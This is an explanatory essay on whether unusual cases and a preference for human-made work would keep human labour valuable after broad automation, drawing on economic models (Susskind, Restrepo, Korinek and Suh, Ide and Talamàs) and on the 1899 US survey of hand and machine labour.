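# Do unusual cases and a preference for human work keep human labour valuable after broad automation?

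## Two reasons human work might keep its value

Some occupations almost vanished once a machine that could do the work went on sale, while others have employed people alongside such machines for decades. Two common explanations for why these jobs survived are that the work varies too much for a machine to handle and that buyers want a person to do it. Economists have begun to ask whether either explanation would still hold if machines could do nearly everything that people can.

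A tailor can earn a living from both unusual cases and a preference for human work. Suppose one who makes suits to order has two customers. The first has a 48-inch chest and a 34-inch waist, and no ready-made suit fits him. The second could wear a standard size, but he likes knowing that a particular person cut and sewed his jacket, and he would think less of an identical one from a factory. Their orders look the same in the tailor's order book. If someone built a machine that could measure any body and sew a perfect suit for it, the first customer would switch as soon as the machine cost less, while the second might stay with the tailor.

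### Bodies that standard sizes do not fit

Economists usually treat a job as a bundle of tasks, each of which is one step of production, such as taking a measurement or sewing in a sleeve. Susskind, in *What Will Remain for People to Do*, calls this approach the dominant framework for studying how technology affects the labour market. Monday's customer disrupts several of the tailor's tasks at once. He is a nonstandard case, meaning an item of work so different from the usual ones that the normal procedure or machine setting does not fit it.

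The US military regularly handles cases like his, and it does so to get the fit right, not out of a preference for handmade work. DLA Troop Support (2020), the agency that supplies the uniforms, offers a range of sizes meant to "fit most people" and provides a made-to-measure garment for anyone else. Staff must first have the service member try on several standard sizes. The order booklet has entries for back width, biceps, seat, posture and a dozen or so other ways a body can differ from the pattern. According to the U.S. Army's *Custom-sized ACU available at clothing sales*, the special garment costs the same as one off the shelf and takes six to eight weeks. A coordinator of the programme named McCoy orders his own uniforms this way because the standard ones constrict his shoulders, arms and chest.

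A long tail consists of many kinds of case that are each rare but together make up a large share of the work. In tailoring, these might include customers with long arms, a stoop, or one shoulder lower than the other. If 200 unusual builds each turn up in one customer in a thousand, and no customer has two of them, a fifth of customers have an unusual build. A firm that had to adapt its machines separately to all 200 builds might well find it cheaper to use a tailor.

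This reason for employing the tailor disappears if a machine can fit clothes to any body. It can also disappear without better machines, through standardisation, which means changing the product, the input or the surroundings so that fewer nonstandard cases arise. For example, clothing makers add half-sizes and stretch fabric, or offices stop expecting suits.

### Buyers who want a person

A 2008 dispute in London illustrates the difference between the two reasons. A menswear shop called Sartoriani advertised "bespoke" suits at £495. Machines abroad cut the cloth, and staff in Britain then adjusted each suit by hand. On nearby Savile Row, known for its tailors, a bespoke suit started at more than £3,000 and took at least 50 hours of hand work, as The National reported in *Bespoke or not bespoke?* The tailors were furious that Sartoriani used the word. Britain's advertising regulator sided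 with Sartoriani, reasoning that customers would expect a bespoke suit to match their measurements, but that most would not expect it to be made entirely by hand.

Sartoriani sold the fit without most of the hand work, at about a sixth of the price. For a customer with an awkward build, the fit may have been the main thing a tailor had to offer. Savile Row's remaining advantage was partly quality and partly the makers themselves. Richard Anderson, one of the street's tailors, did not separate the two when he explained the difference in Adam of London's *Savile Row*. He said that his firm creates each suit from scratch and that the hand work in its coats is "paramount".

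Susskind separates the two reasons by asking whether people value an outcome or the process behind it. One of Susskind's examples is a hand-tailored suit, which people buy partly because a person sewed it. A machine can deliver the outcome, a suit that fits, but however good its stitching, it can't supply a process in which a person did the sewing.

The human premium measures this preference as the extra amount a buyer pays because a person did the work, with the product otherwise the same. Some of the gap of more than £2,500 between the two London suits was probably a human premium, but the suits also differed in pattern, fittings and finish, so the prices alone cannot show how much. Savile Row also supported few people. In *No longer suits you, sir* (2008), the BBC counted 17 tailors making just over 3,000 bespoke suits a year, with about 100 people working on or near the street.

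### A test for work that lasts

The tailor's two customers differ in whether they would still choose a human if a machine did the work equally well for less. "Equally well" covers everything about the result except who produced it. Work that would go to the machine in that case is a transitional niche, meaning that it stays human only until machines become more capable or cheaper.

Plenty of work that looks safe from automation isn't protected by a preference for human workers. Susskind notes that robots can already fold laundry more productively than people, but households still pay cleaners because the robots are so expensive. Cleaners could lose that advantage if robots become cheaper. Chess is different because people value watching humans play even though machines play better. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and today a human player may add nothing even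 as a machine's partner. Yet people still watch human games, in numbers that the *New York Times* in 2022 compared with the boom of 1972.

Habit can look like a preference for human work. Professionals often say that their work needs a personal touch, but Susskind replies that many of them confuse the way people have always solved a problem with the solution itself. Shoppers dealt with friendly cashiers for generations, and taxpayers dealt with accountants, but when self-checkouts and tax software arrived, many turned out to want only the groceries and the completed return. Even if people have long bought something from a person, that is weak evidence of a human premium unless a machine was also on offer.

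Even when customers prefer human work, demand for it can shrink, because they will pay only so much extra for it. Suppose a hand-sewn suit costs £1,500 and an equally good machine-made one costs £500. Customers willing to pay over £1,000 extra for human work stay with the tailor. If the machine-made suit falls to £100, the tailor keeps only those who would pay over £1,400 extra. The machine-made suit might also become better than the tailor's, which would reduce the extra amount customers would pay for the tailor's work. Susskind thinks it unlikely that people will always choose a human process however good the alternative becomes, and adds that tastes may shift, perhaps even towards machine-made things.

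Susskind also gives two reasons human work might last that the tailor's shop does not illustrate. One is moral. Some people believe a human judge should pass sentence, however good a machine's verdicts are. Like customers who prefer a human tailor, they care about the process, but out of duty rather than taste.

The other reason is comparative advantage. Even if machines did everything better than people, it could pay to use them only where their lead is greatest and leave the rest to people. Susskind imagines that the footballer Lionel Messi is secretly the world's fastest knitter. Messi should still play football, because an hour of knitting would cost him an hour of a footballer's pay. In the same way, a machine's owner might leave tailoring to a human tailor if the machine could earn more doing other work. Counting those lost earnings, the machine would not be doing the tailoring "for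 less".

Restrepo (2025), in a chapter on the long-run economics of artificial general intelligence, finds that wages converge to the value of the computing power needed to reproduce the human work. If the computing power needed to reproduce an hour of the tailor's sewing is worth £2, a customer who places no premium on human work has no reason to pay the tailor more than that for the hour.

### Three meanings of "valuable"

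"Human labour stays valuable" can mean that people still have jobs, that those jobs pay well, or that the labour share doesn't fall. The labour share is the fraction of total income that people earn from work rather than from owning capital such as machines, buildings and land. These three measures can move in different directions.

Suppose a town has a total income of £10 million a year and ten tailors who earn £40,000 each. Machines then take over all the other work, and the town's income grows to £40 million. The townspeople still want suits made by a person, so all ten tailors keep their jobs, but their pay could rise or fall.

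| | Tailors | Pay of each | Town's income | Tailors' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10 | £40,000 | £10 million | 4% |
| After, if pay falls | 10 | £30,000 | £40 million | 0.75% |
| After, if pay doubles | 10 | £80,000 | £40 million | 2% |

Tailors' pay might fall because people who have lost other jobs offer to sew for less. It might double because richer customers bid for the tailors' time. Even if it doubles, the tailors' share of the town's income falls from 4 to 2 per cent, because the owners of the machines have gained far more. Each tailor would have to earn £160,000 to keep the share at 4 per cent. Nobody else in the town now works for pay, so the tailors' share is also the town's whole labour share. Every row still has tailors, so checking only whether the job survives would not distinguish these outcomes.

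American taxi drivers show that employment in an occupation can rise while pay falls. Drivers once earned more by knowing the streets, but satellite navigation made that knowledge available to everyone. The economist Neil Thompson described the result to MIT Sloan as "lower wages, but many more drivers". According to MIT lecture slides (2026), taxi-driver employment rose by 209 per cent between 2000 and 2018. Ride-hailing apps arrived in the same period, so navigation probably does not explain the whole increase.

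The pattern extends well beyond taxis. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) argue that automation's effect on an occupation depends on which of its tasks are automated. They tracked more than 300 occupations from 1980 to 2018. Where automation removed the tasks that required the most expertise, wages fell and employment rose, because less skilled people could now do the job. Where it removed the simpler tasks, wages rose and employment fell. By this reasoning, if a machine drafted perfect patterns, anyone who could sew could work as a tailor. If it did only the plain sewing, there would be fewer tailors, but they would be expert cutters and better paid.

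The labour share can fall while employment barely changes. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) shows that output in American business outside farming grew by 2.5 per cent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, while hours worked rose by 0.2 per cent and hourly pay, after inflation, fell by 0.1 per cent. The labour share that quarter was the lowest since the series began in 1947, at 52.8 per cent according to the later figure in the Bureau's *Labor share at its lowest level*. Many things affect the labour share, so this figure does not measure the effect of AI.

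### What broad automation would mean

Broad automation here means what Restrepo calls artificial general intelligence, the point at which it becomes feasible to do all economically valuable work with computing power. As of December 2026 that has not happened, though AI has taken on a good deal of office work. Furman (2026), in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, wrote that if he were running the White House Council of Economic Advisers again, he would "somewhat regretfully and sadly" choose today's AI systems over 20 of its economists. In a note introducing Imas, Koh and Legg's *The Economics of Intelligence* (2026), however, Alex Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, called the wider economy "almost remarkably unchanged" despite exponential gains in what AI agents can do. He expected the effects to appear in wages before employment.

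Economists disagree about how much a preference for human work would support the value of labour after broad automation. Imas, in *What will be scarce?* (2026), expects spending and jobs to move into what he calls the relational sector, meaning goods and services whose value partly depends on a person's involvement, from nursing to bespoke tailoring. Adam Ozimek also expects lasting demand for "the human touch", in the Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch* (2026). Philip Trammell, in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), discusses human-intrinsic goods, such as a concert with live musicians, which count as that good only if a person makes or performs them. He accepts that people will keep wanting these goods but doubts that they will keep labour's share of income high.

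Imas and Trammell disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Imas grants that the labour share may well fall, and Trammell takes no position on whether wages will rise. But Imas expects labour to remain a substantial part of the economy, while Trammell thinks its share will probably approach zero.

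## Economic theory of unusual cases

The customer with the 48-inch chest stays with his tailor only while nobody finds it worthwhile to adapt a machine to his build. Simple arithmetic shows when adapting one becomes worthwhile. The effect this then has on the tailor's pay is harder to work out, and economists' answers depend on their assumptions about machines, capital and land.

### When a kind of case is worth automating

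Suppose a firm expects n cases of some kind over a machine's working life. A person handles each case for h and the machine handles it for m. Before the machine can handle any of them, the firm must pay the adaptation cost, F, which is the one-off cost of making a machine able to handle one more kind of case. The money might go on tooling, programming or tests. People would do all the work for nh, and the machine would do it for F + nm. The machine is cheaper when

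n(h − m) > F.

Adapting a machine to handle a type of case is worthwhile only if the saving on each case, multiplied by the number of cases, exceeds the cost of adapting it. If the cases are rare, a machine might not be worth adapting even if it could handle each one for a tenth of what a person costs.

Suppose an insurer receives 100,000 kinds of claim. The most common kind arises 1,000,000 times, the second most common 500,000 times, and the kind ranked r arises 1,000,000/r times, so the rarest arises ten times. The total is about 12.1 million claims. Handling a claim costs $10 with a person and $1 with a machine, so using a machine saves $9 per claim.

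| Adaptation cost per kind | Claims needed to repay it | Kinds worth automating | Share of claims they cover | Claims left to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | about 5,600 | about 180 | 48% | 6.3 million |
| $500 | about 56 | about 18,000 | 86% | 1.7 million |
| Just under $90 | 10 | 100,000 | 100% | none |

When automating a kind of claim costs $50,000, the insurer automates fewer than one kind in 500, but those kinds make up nearly half its claims. At $500, people still handle 82,000 of the 100,000 kinds, but they lose almost three-quarters of the claims they handled at $50,000. Counting the kinds of work that people still do can therefore badly overstate how much work they have. Below $90, people handle no claims at all, even though the rarest claims are as unusual as before.

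Lower running costs matter much less here. If the machine cost nothing to run, the saving would rise from $9 to $10, and at an adaptation cost of $50,000 the insurer would automate 200 kinds instead of 180. Businesses' use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, fits this pattern. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) found that tasks typical of computing and mathematical jobs cost over 50 per cent more to run than sales tasks, yet businesses used Claude for them far more. It concluded that firms probably look first for valuable work that the model can do well.

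Running costs do matter when a person has to check everything the machine produces. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026) gives a worked example of a system that saves $2.00 a case before checks. Human review costs $1.80 and the remaining losses come to $0.30, so the owner loses ten cents on every case. In the rule's terms, m is greater than h, so a larger n only increases the total loss.

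Firms can also raise n by sharing a machine. If ten insurers with the same mix of claims split the cost of one system, each kind of claim arises ten times as often. At $50,000 a kind, they would automate about 1,800 kinds, covering 67 per cent of claims. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) estimates that a single firm would find 89.2 per cent of technically feasible tasks in computer vision (software that interprets images) not worth automating, because development would cost more than the wages saved. This figure falls steadily as more firms share a system. Much of the work that looks too varied to automate may therefore be spread too thinly across employers for any one of them to recover the development cost.

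### One model for many kinds

A general-purpose AI model lowers F for many kinds of case at once. Because developers train it on a wide variety of material, a firm can adapt it to a new kind of case with instructions and a few examples, where it might once have commissioned a separate program. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) cites a survey of around 100 large American companies in which 94 per cent were using existing models of this sort and 6 per cent were building specialised ones.

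With separate programs at $50,000 each, the insurer spends $9 million to cover 180 kinds of claim and saves $52 million in handling costs, for a net gain of $43 million. With a general model that costs $500 to adapt to each kind, the same $9 million covers 18,000 kinds and saves $93 million, for a net gain of $84 million. The insurer would therefore pay up to $41 million for access to the model. Thousands of rare kinds of claim can together justify that sum, although a kind that arises 100 times saves only $900.

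Some of F may be hard to reduce. Someone still has to notice that a kind of claim exists, find past examples to test the model on, and decide who is responsible for its mistakes. For a kind of claim that turns up ten times, those steps could easily cost more than $90, even if the model needs no new training.

### Tacit knowledge and controlled surroundings

Before general-purpose models, adaptation was often so expensive because people could not explain how they did the work. Autor (2015), in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?*, calls this Polanyi's paradox, after the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "we know more than we can tell". Autor's example is recognising a chair. Any child can tell a chair from a small table, but nobody can write down how they do it. A programmer who lists a seat, legs, arms and a back will miss chairs that have no back, and dropping the back from the list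 makes small tables count as chairs.

Autor describes two ways round the problem. One is environmental control, in which engineers simplify the surroundings until an inflexible machine can work in them. Robots fit windscreens in car factories, where every car arrives in the same position with a clean, empty frame. A human technician replaces a windscreen that cracks on the road, because the robot could not handle the broken glass and the used frame.

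Amazon's warehouses mixed the two kinds of work. Robots from Kiva Systems, which Amazon bought in 2012, carried whole shelves across a level floor to people who picked out the goods by hand, so the robots never had to grasp an unfamiliar object. Roads are also a form of environmental control, on a large scale. Americans have covered about 43,000 square miles, roughly the area of Ohio, with hard surfaces, mostly roads and car parks.

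Controlling a machine's surroundings is a form of standardisation, like the shoe lasts that let factories make shoes around a fixed set of foot shapes. It merges many rare kinds of case into a few common ones, so n rises and the old machine becomes worth using. Unusual work can therefore disappear even if machines stay as clumsy as before. This control has a one-off cost, which helps to explain why carmakers control a factory floor but nobody controls the roadside.

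The other way is machine learning, in which a program infers the pattern from examples. In 2015 Autor found the results "inconsistent" and did not expect machines to take over the vast majority of tasks soon. He reported that some researchers expected machine learning to overtake people, while others suspected it would be right on average but miss many of the most important exceptions.

Advances in AI since then have given the optimists much more support. Ide and Talamàs start from the premise that AI can acquire tacit knowledge, and cite Klarna, a payments company that automated the work of more than 700 customer service agents. The doubt about exceptions is harder to dismiss, because a program can have a high average score and still fail on unusual cases. A program that handled the 180 most common kinds of claim perfectly would get 48 per cent of the insurer's claims right, but this would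 be no evidence that it could handle the other 99,820 kinds.

### Passing hard problems up

The adaptation rule assumes that the firm knows which kind of case it has before deciding who should handle it, but often nobody knows until someone has tried to handle it. *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (Garicano, 2000) shows how firms can organise work around this difficulty. Production workers learn to solve the most common or easiest problems and pass the rest up to specialists. Specialists then spend their time only on hard problems, and production workers don't have to learn things they would seldom use. Offices that send exceptions to a senior clerk work this way.

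Suppose each worker can solve 80 per cent of problems and an expert can solve all of them. The expert can answer a question in a tenth of the time a worker spends on a case. If 50 workers each take one case, they will have ten questions, enough to fill the expert's time. The expert's answers raise the number of cases solved from 40 to 50, whereas an expert working alone would have solved only one case in that time. This is why experts in firms organised this way can earn much more than workers who know only slightly less.

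Ide and Talamàs add AI agents to this model. If the agents have about as much knowledge as a worker, they take over routine cases and move some human workers up into problem-solving. The least knowledgeable people lose, because they compete with the agents and get help from weaker experts. If the agents have about as much knowledge as an expert, they move some human experts down into routine work. The least knowledgeable people then gain, because they can get good help cheaply. In both cases the most knowledgeable people gain, and anyone whose knowledge exactly matches the agents' loses.

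The result changes if the AI can give advice but cannot take on cases itself. The least knowledgeable workers are then better off, because they get the AI's help without having to compete with it. The most knowledgeable are worse off, because they have no AI agents to put to work. Total output is also lower.

By Ide and Talamàs's wage formula, the expert's pay stays the same when the exception rate (the share of cases a machine cannot finish and passes to a person) falls from 20 per cent to 1 per cent. If AI agents replace the 50 workers and solve 80 per cent of cases, the expert supports 50 agents and adds ten solved cases. If the agents improve to 99 per cent, the expert can support 1,000 of them, which together still pass on ten cases, so the expert still adds ten. At an exception rate of zero, the agents pass on no cases, and Ide and Talamàs find that the most knowledgeable people then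 lose.

In this model, an expert's pay stays high until just before the work ends, so high pay is poor evidence that the work will last. High pay also depends on there always being more work to do. If the number of cases stays at 50,000, a fall in the exception rate from 20 per cent to 1 per cent cuts the number of experts needed from 1,000 to 50, and the original 1,000 would presumably bid down each other's pay. Ide and Talamàs assume that opportunities for production never run out. In an extension where computing power outstrips those opportunities, everyone who knows less than the AI becomes unemployed.

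Their model also ranks people and machines on a single scale, so whoever can solve a harder problem can also solve every easier one. *The Turing Valley* (2024) drops this assumption. In its model, a person and a machine can each solve problems the other can't, and some problems require both working together. Machines attempt problems first and refer their failures to people. Even someone who can solve fewer problems overall than the machine therefore has a role, as long as the gaps in the machine's knowledge last.

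### Whether the hard tasks run out

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, ask whether machines would ever run out of human tasks to take over. They rank tasks by complexity, measured by the computing power a machine would need to do them. Adding up a spreadsheet needs very little, while walking on two legs over rough ground needs a lot. Machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises as computing improves. The economy needs all the tasks, and more of one is a poor replacement for another, so people can earn good money from the tasks that machines cannot do.

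If human tasks have a maximum complexity, machines reach it and wages collapse to the cost of using machines for the same work. A maximum seems likely, since the brain's computing capacity is finite. The collapse starts before machines can do every task, because people crowd into the few tasks left. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, with ten units of capital for each unit of labour, wages rise until machines can do about 83 per cent of tasks, then fall by about 85 per cent, reaching their lowest point when machines can do 91 per cent.

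If task complexity has no maximum, wages depend on how thick the tail of the distribution is, meaning how many tasks are far too complex for machines. If the most complex task that machines can do becomes ten times as complex, that might remove nine-tenths of the remaining human tasks when the tail is thin, but a fifth when it is thick. Wages also depend on how fast people save and build new machines, because more capital makes labour relatively scarcer. Korinek and Suh describe this as a race between automation and capital accumulation.

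The formulas and simulation values of Korinek and Suh give these long-run results:

| Yearly fall in the share of tasks left to people | Growth of output | Growth of wages | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2% | Settles at about 57% |
| 5% | 10% | 10% | Settles at about 29% |
| 12% | 18% | 12% | Shrinks towards zero |
| 20% | 18% | None, after a collapse | Shrinks towards zero |

The growth rates illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts. Korinek and Suh's proposition gives a labour share of one in cases like the 12 per cent row, but this must be a mistake, because wages grow more slowly than output in their own formula. The row matters because it shows wages rising quickly for ever while labour's share of income falls towards zero. The table doesn't show what would happen to employment, because the model assumes that everyone works.

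A tail of complex tasks is different from a long tail of rare cases. An insurance claim can be rare but simple, in which case people handle it only until adapting machines to it becomes cheap enough. A thick tail of complex tasks protects wages only if machines cannot yet do those tasks at any price. Broad automation, by definition, leaves no such tasks. Korinek and Suh's more optimistic result therefore describes a world where broad automation is never complete, and gives no reason to expect high wages if it is.

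They also simulate a burst of rapid automation that leaves a tail of harder tasks unautomated. Wages collapse within a few years, then begin to recover in about the ninth year, once enough capital has built up to make labour scarce again. A fall in wages would therefore not by itself prove that human work had permanently lost its value.

### Pay limited by the cost of computing

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, asks what people would still do and earn if machines could do everything. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which the economy needs more of to keep growing, from supplementary work, whose supply can stay fixed as the economy grows. Producing energy or food is bottleneck work, while his examples of supplementary work include crafts, hospitality and customer support. As computing power expands, machines take on all the bottleneck work, though people may work alongside them.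 Some supplementary work may stay entirely human.

Bespoke tailoring and handling unusual insurance claims could well be supplementary work, so people might go on doing them indefinitely. In Restrepo's account, such work stays human because so many people are available to do it that their wages are too low to justify using a machine. If their pay rose above the value of the computing power needed to replace them, someone would automate the job. People could therefore stay employed in this work without their wages ever growing.

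The limit on pay is the computing power needed to do the work multiplied by the value of a unit of computing power. If better software halves the computing power needed for every task in the economy, each unit produces twice as much and is worth twice as much, so the limit stays the same. If the software halves only the computing power needed for tailoring, for example because machines can now fit odd shapes, the tailor's limit falls by about half.

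The labour share falls toward zero because computing power can keep growing while the number of people does not. Restrepo puts the capacity of the world's computers at about 10²¹ operations a second, a human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸, and the eventual limit of computing at perhaps 10⁵⁴. Even on the low estimate, eight billion brains have about 80,000 times the capacity of the world's computers, so computing must grow a great deal before human work looks negligible by this measure. Less growth would be enough if machines can do people's jobs without matching the whole brain, which seems likely.

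Restrepo nonetheless finds that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before. If some of them moved to a zone without AI and produced things the old way, they would earn their old wages, so an efficient economy must be getting at least that much from their work outside the zone. The argument covers total wages, so particular workers could still earn much less. It assumes that labour and computing power are the only scarce inputs.

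### Comparative advantage when machines are better at everything

People might keep handling unusual cases, even if machines are better at them, because of comparative advantage. Suppose a machine can settle 100 standard claims or 10 unusual ones in an hour, and a person can settle two standard claims or one unusual one. The machine is faster at both, but settling one unusual claim means settling ten fewer standard ones if the machine does it, and only two fewer if the person does.

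If standard claims pay $1 each, the machine earns $100 an hour on them, and its owner would want at least $10 to take on an unusual claim. A person can undercut that price and earn up to $10 an hour on unusual claims, against $2 on standard ones, and so has a job even though the machine is ten times faster at settling them.

A better machine can erase the person's advantage. If it learns to settle 50 unusual claims an hour, each one takes it as long as two standard claims, the same ratio as for the person. The person can then charge at most $2 for an unusual claim. A general-purpose model that lowers adaptation costs has this effect because it improves the machine most at the cases it used to handle badly.

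Growth in demand does not keep the person's work valuable either. Restrepo points out that machines can no longer leave all the unusual claims to people once the machines' side of the economy is much larger. People cannot settle an ever-growing number of claims, so machines have to settle some of them too, and the machines' cost then sets the price of them all. Similarly, in trade theory, a country can make cloth and leave wine to its neighbour, but a very large country may make both goods and set their relative price, while its small neighbour specialises.

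Cheaper machine time lowers the person's wage, but it also lowers the price of what machines produce. Suppose owners build so many machines that an hour of machine time falls from $100 to $5. An unusual claim now costs 50 cents by machine, so the person, who handles one an hour, can earn at most 50 cents an hour. The price of a standard claim also falls, to 5 cents, so an hour's pay still buys ten of them. If machines made everything people buy, and it all became cheaper at the same rate, the person would be no worse off. But if rent stayed the same, the person could not afford a flat on 50 cents an hour.

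Land and other inputs in fixed supply are therefore the weak point in the hopeful argument. When Korinek and Suh add such an input to their model, wages end up equal to the return on capital even if the tail of human tasks is thick and endless. The fixed input makes each new machine less productive than the last, so people eventually stop adding machines, but automation continues. In a simulation where the fixed input takes a tenth of income and automation proceeds at its ordinary pace, wages peak after about 10 years and labour is no longer scarce after 25.

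Restrepo concedes that his zone without AI would have to compete with everyone else for land. He thinks the damage would be limited, partly because AI would help expand the supply of land and energy. He adds that combined income from wages and land would still rise, though this is less reassuring for workers who rent their premises than for those who own them.

Scarce inputs can also eliminate the job. Suppose the person who settles unusual claims produces $10 of value an hour but needs a desk in a building where a machine's owner would pay $12 an hour for the same space. No insurer would hire that person, even for nothing. Trammell notes in the Forethought essay that in the most straightforward models comparative advantage raises wages, much as Italians earn more than they would if they were the only people in the world. But he allows that wages could fall to zero, partly because customers'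 time is also scarce. Most people would not go back to slow, bumpy horse rides even if they were free. Someone with a flooded house might likewise turn down a free claims adjuster who takes three weeks if a machine can settle the claim that afternoon.

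## What factory records from the 1890s show

Economists can check some of these ideas against an unusually detailed record of machines replacing human labour. In 1894 the US Congress told the Commissioner of Labor, Carroll D. Wright, to investigate how machinery affected workers and the cost of production. His staff published the results in 1899 as *Hand and Machine Labor*. For each of several hundred products, they compared a workshop that made it by hand with a factory that made it by machine. They listed the tools, workers and time used for every task in both.

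The products were very specific, such as a dozen steel garden rakes, which a factory made in 16 tasks. Cutting the iron to size with water-powered shears took 2 minutes 24 seconds. Inspecting the rakes and overseeing the works took 24 minutes and needed no tools.

Wright never managed to add up the results, and complained that it was "impossible to carry out calculations" with so much detail. More than a century later, Atack, Margo and Rhode (2019) added them up by computer in *"Automation" of Manufacturing in the Late Nineteenth Century*. Their main comparison covers 610 production units, each a fixed quantity of one product, with 7,152 tasks in the workshops and 12,473 in the factories. On average the factories needed about a seventh of the workshops' working time, though only 48 per cent of factory tasks used steam or water power.

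### Tasks that factories left to people

To find out why some tasks stayed unpowered, Atack, Margo and Rhode (2022), in *Mechanization Takes Command?*, examined the verbs in Wright's task descriptions. They gave the verbs, but not the survey, to an expert on the history of technology, who judged which actions machines could perform anywhere in the world by the end of the century. Cutting, sewing, smoothing, stitching and conveying were the most common actions the expert thought machines could do. Making, overseeing, putting, finishing and marking were the most common actions the expert thought machines could do barely or not at all. This second group relied on human judgement, and its requirements varied from case to case.

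The expert's list predicts fairly well what factories did. The totals that Atack and colleagues report for 4,405 steps found in both workshop and factory imply that about 72 per cent of the "difficult" steps stayed unpowered, against 39 per cent of the rest. But there were few difficult steps, so they made up only about three in ten of the unpowered ones. Most steps that factories left to people were therefore of a kind that a machine somewhere could perform. Some probably came up too seldom to justify the cost of adapting a machine. Some may also have been harder than others described by the same verb, since cutting iron bars to length is easier to mechanise than cutting matching pieces from a hide.

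*De-skilling*, a later paper by Atack, Margo and Rhode, remarks that the difficult activities remained impossible to automate until the recent arrival of AI. If this is right, such work was a transitional niche that lasted more than a century.

Atack and colleagues sorted the survey's job titles by skill and found that skilled craft workers' average share of the time fell even in steps that stayed unpowered, from 42 to 18 per cent. In steps that factories powered, it fell from 44 to 8 per cent. An artisan had spent years learning a trade, but a factory worker needed only a task or two and could often learn them quickly on the job. Factories could therefore hire cheaper workers for many of the remaining hand tasks.

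Dividing up the work also made people faster. Power explains only a quarter to a third of the time saved on the matched steps. The division of labour accounts for about half as much as power, though this estimate is a correlation and may not be causal.

About a third of the factory tasks were new, while factories dropped only 4 per cent of the workshop tasks. Supervision, inspection and related jobs such as packing made up about a fifth of the new tasks. An artisan who makes a whole rake is responsible for its quality, but when six men each do part of the job, someone else has to check the result. Another 15 per cent of the new tasks were done by the engineers and firemen who ran the steam engines.

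These new tasks offset little of the labour that factories saved on each product. They were mostly short, and took about 16 per cent of factory time. If a product had needed 100 hours by hand, the factory needed about 14, including roughly two for new tasks. Manufacturing employment still grew enormously, which Atack and colleagues attribute mainly to the huge increase in output. That growth depended on customers buying many times more goods, and on people still being needed to make them. Broad automation would remove the second condition, because machines could do the inspecting and supervising too.

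### Shoes in standard sizes

The survey's comparison of men's shoes clearly shows a factory eliminating nonstandard work without a machine that could handle it. Wright's staff timed a bespoke shoemaker making one pair of medium-grade laced shoes in calf leather and a factory making 1,500 pairs, then scaled both sets of times to 100 pairs.

A last is the wooden form around which a shoemaker builds a shoe. The bespoke shoemaker traced each of the customer's feet, cut a pattern and carved lasts to match. Producing the lasts took 54 minutes 24 seconds a pair, or almost 91 hours for 100 customers. The factory instead bought lasts in standard sizes from specialist suppliers, who turned them on lathes, and used them to make thousands of pairs of shoes.

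A shoemaker who spent 54 minutes carving a last for one person's feet could charge only that customer for the time. Spread over 1,000 pairs, the same 54 minutes would come to about three seconds a pair. The factory had stopped making shoes for particular feet, so none of its machines had to measure a foot or work out what shape would fit it. People whose feet were close to a standard size probably lost little, but someone with one foot much larger than the other had to put up with a poor fit or go on paying a shoemaker. The survey does not record how many people did either.

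The factory still needed plenty of human work. The shoemaker's 72 tasks became 173, of which 80 used steam power. Workers used less judgement in fitting feet and more in matching leather. A shoemaker could cut the uppers for a pair from a single hide, so they matched. The factory cut its parts from many hides, so workers had to match the pieces by look and feel, in eight sorting tasks. Workers also cut many of the parts with scissors and knives instead of steam-powered presses.

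Work done with a powered machine could still depend on the worker's care. To trim surplus leather, a man held the unsoled shoe upside down and turned it rapidly against a moving blade. According to a 1912 account that Atack and colleagues quote, the machine could easily cut off too much or slice into the upper unless he handled the shoe exactly right. The worker presumably adjusted for small differences between shoes while the machine provided the speed.

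Blacksmiths lost much of their work to factories that specialised in ploughs, rakes and other tools. Many smithies closed, while others switched from making things to repairing them. Repair work suits humans because tools break in many different ways, but it did not keep the trade prominent. By the end of the century, the manufacturing census no longer covered blacksmithing, which was considered not worth the trouble of counting.

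Wright's survey cannot show how common any of this was across the economy, because his staff did not choose products at random. Atack and colleagues explain that the staff started with goods that factories already made by machine, then looked for someone who made the same thing by hand or once had. The staff would therefore have missed any trade too varied for a factory to attempt. They also left out bicycles, because nobody had ever made them by hand.

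The choice of factories and goods also favoured machines. The staff sought out the most modern factories, which probably exaggerates the time saved. For about three-quarters of the products, they had to rely on older information about hand work, in one case from 1813. They also tried to avoid factory goods that were worse than the hand-made version, so it is not surprising that they seldom judged the hand-made product better. We can learn little from this about goods that were better made by hand.

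### Trades that stayed varied

The British historian Raphael Samuel collected examples of hard manual work in Victorian industry that fill in part of what the survey missed. Engelsberg Ideas' *The lost worlds of Raphael Samuel* mentions half-naked Londoners who paddled in tubs of seal-skins to soften them, and the glass-blowers who blew every pane of the Crystal Palace. The Victorian Web quotes Samuel's account of firebricks, which workers still made by hand long after machines entered the ordinary brick trade.

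Mining and quarrying changed in the same uneven way. Explosives loosened more rock, but men still had to hew it. Workers still dug clay with long-handled spades for the machines that moulded bricks. Samuel called machinery "extraordinarily lop-sided in its effects", because it saved labour at one stage and could greatly increase the labour needed at another.

These jobs probably survived for different reasons. A rock face varies from one yard to the next, so a quarryman had to judge each piece of work as he came to it. Treading seal-skins in a tub seems to have survived because labour was cheap. Neither reason guaranteed that a job would last; machines now make window glass, for example. We also cannot tell from Samuel's examples what share of workers did such jobs.

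*Endless Novelty* (Scranton, 1997) studies American specialty producers, firms that made goods such as locomotives, machine tools and jewellery to order or in small batches. Samuel Vauclain of the Baldwin locomotive works listed the "impossibility of manufacturing in advance of orders" among his trade's difficulties. According to a review by Thomson (1999), *Philip Scranton, Endless Novelty*, specialty firms produced roughly half of all value added in American manufacturing between 1890 and 1923. Value added is what a firm's output is worth beyond the materials and other supplies it buys. Scranton's article *Diversity in Diversity* (1991) gives a figure of slightly less than half for 1909, which he calls crude because many census categories mixed specialty goods with mass-produced ones.

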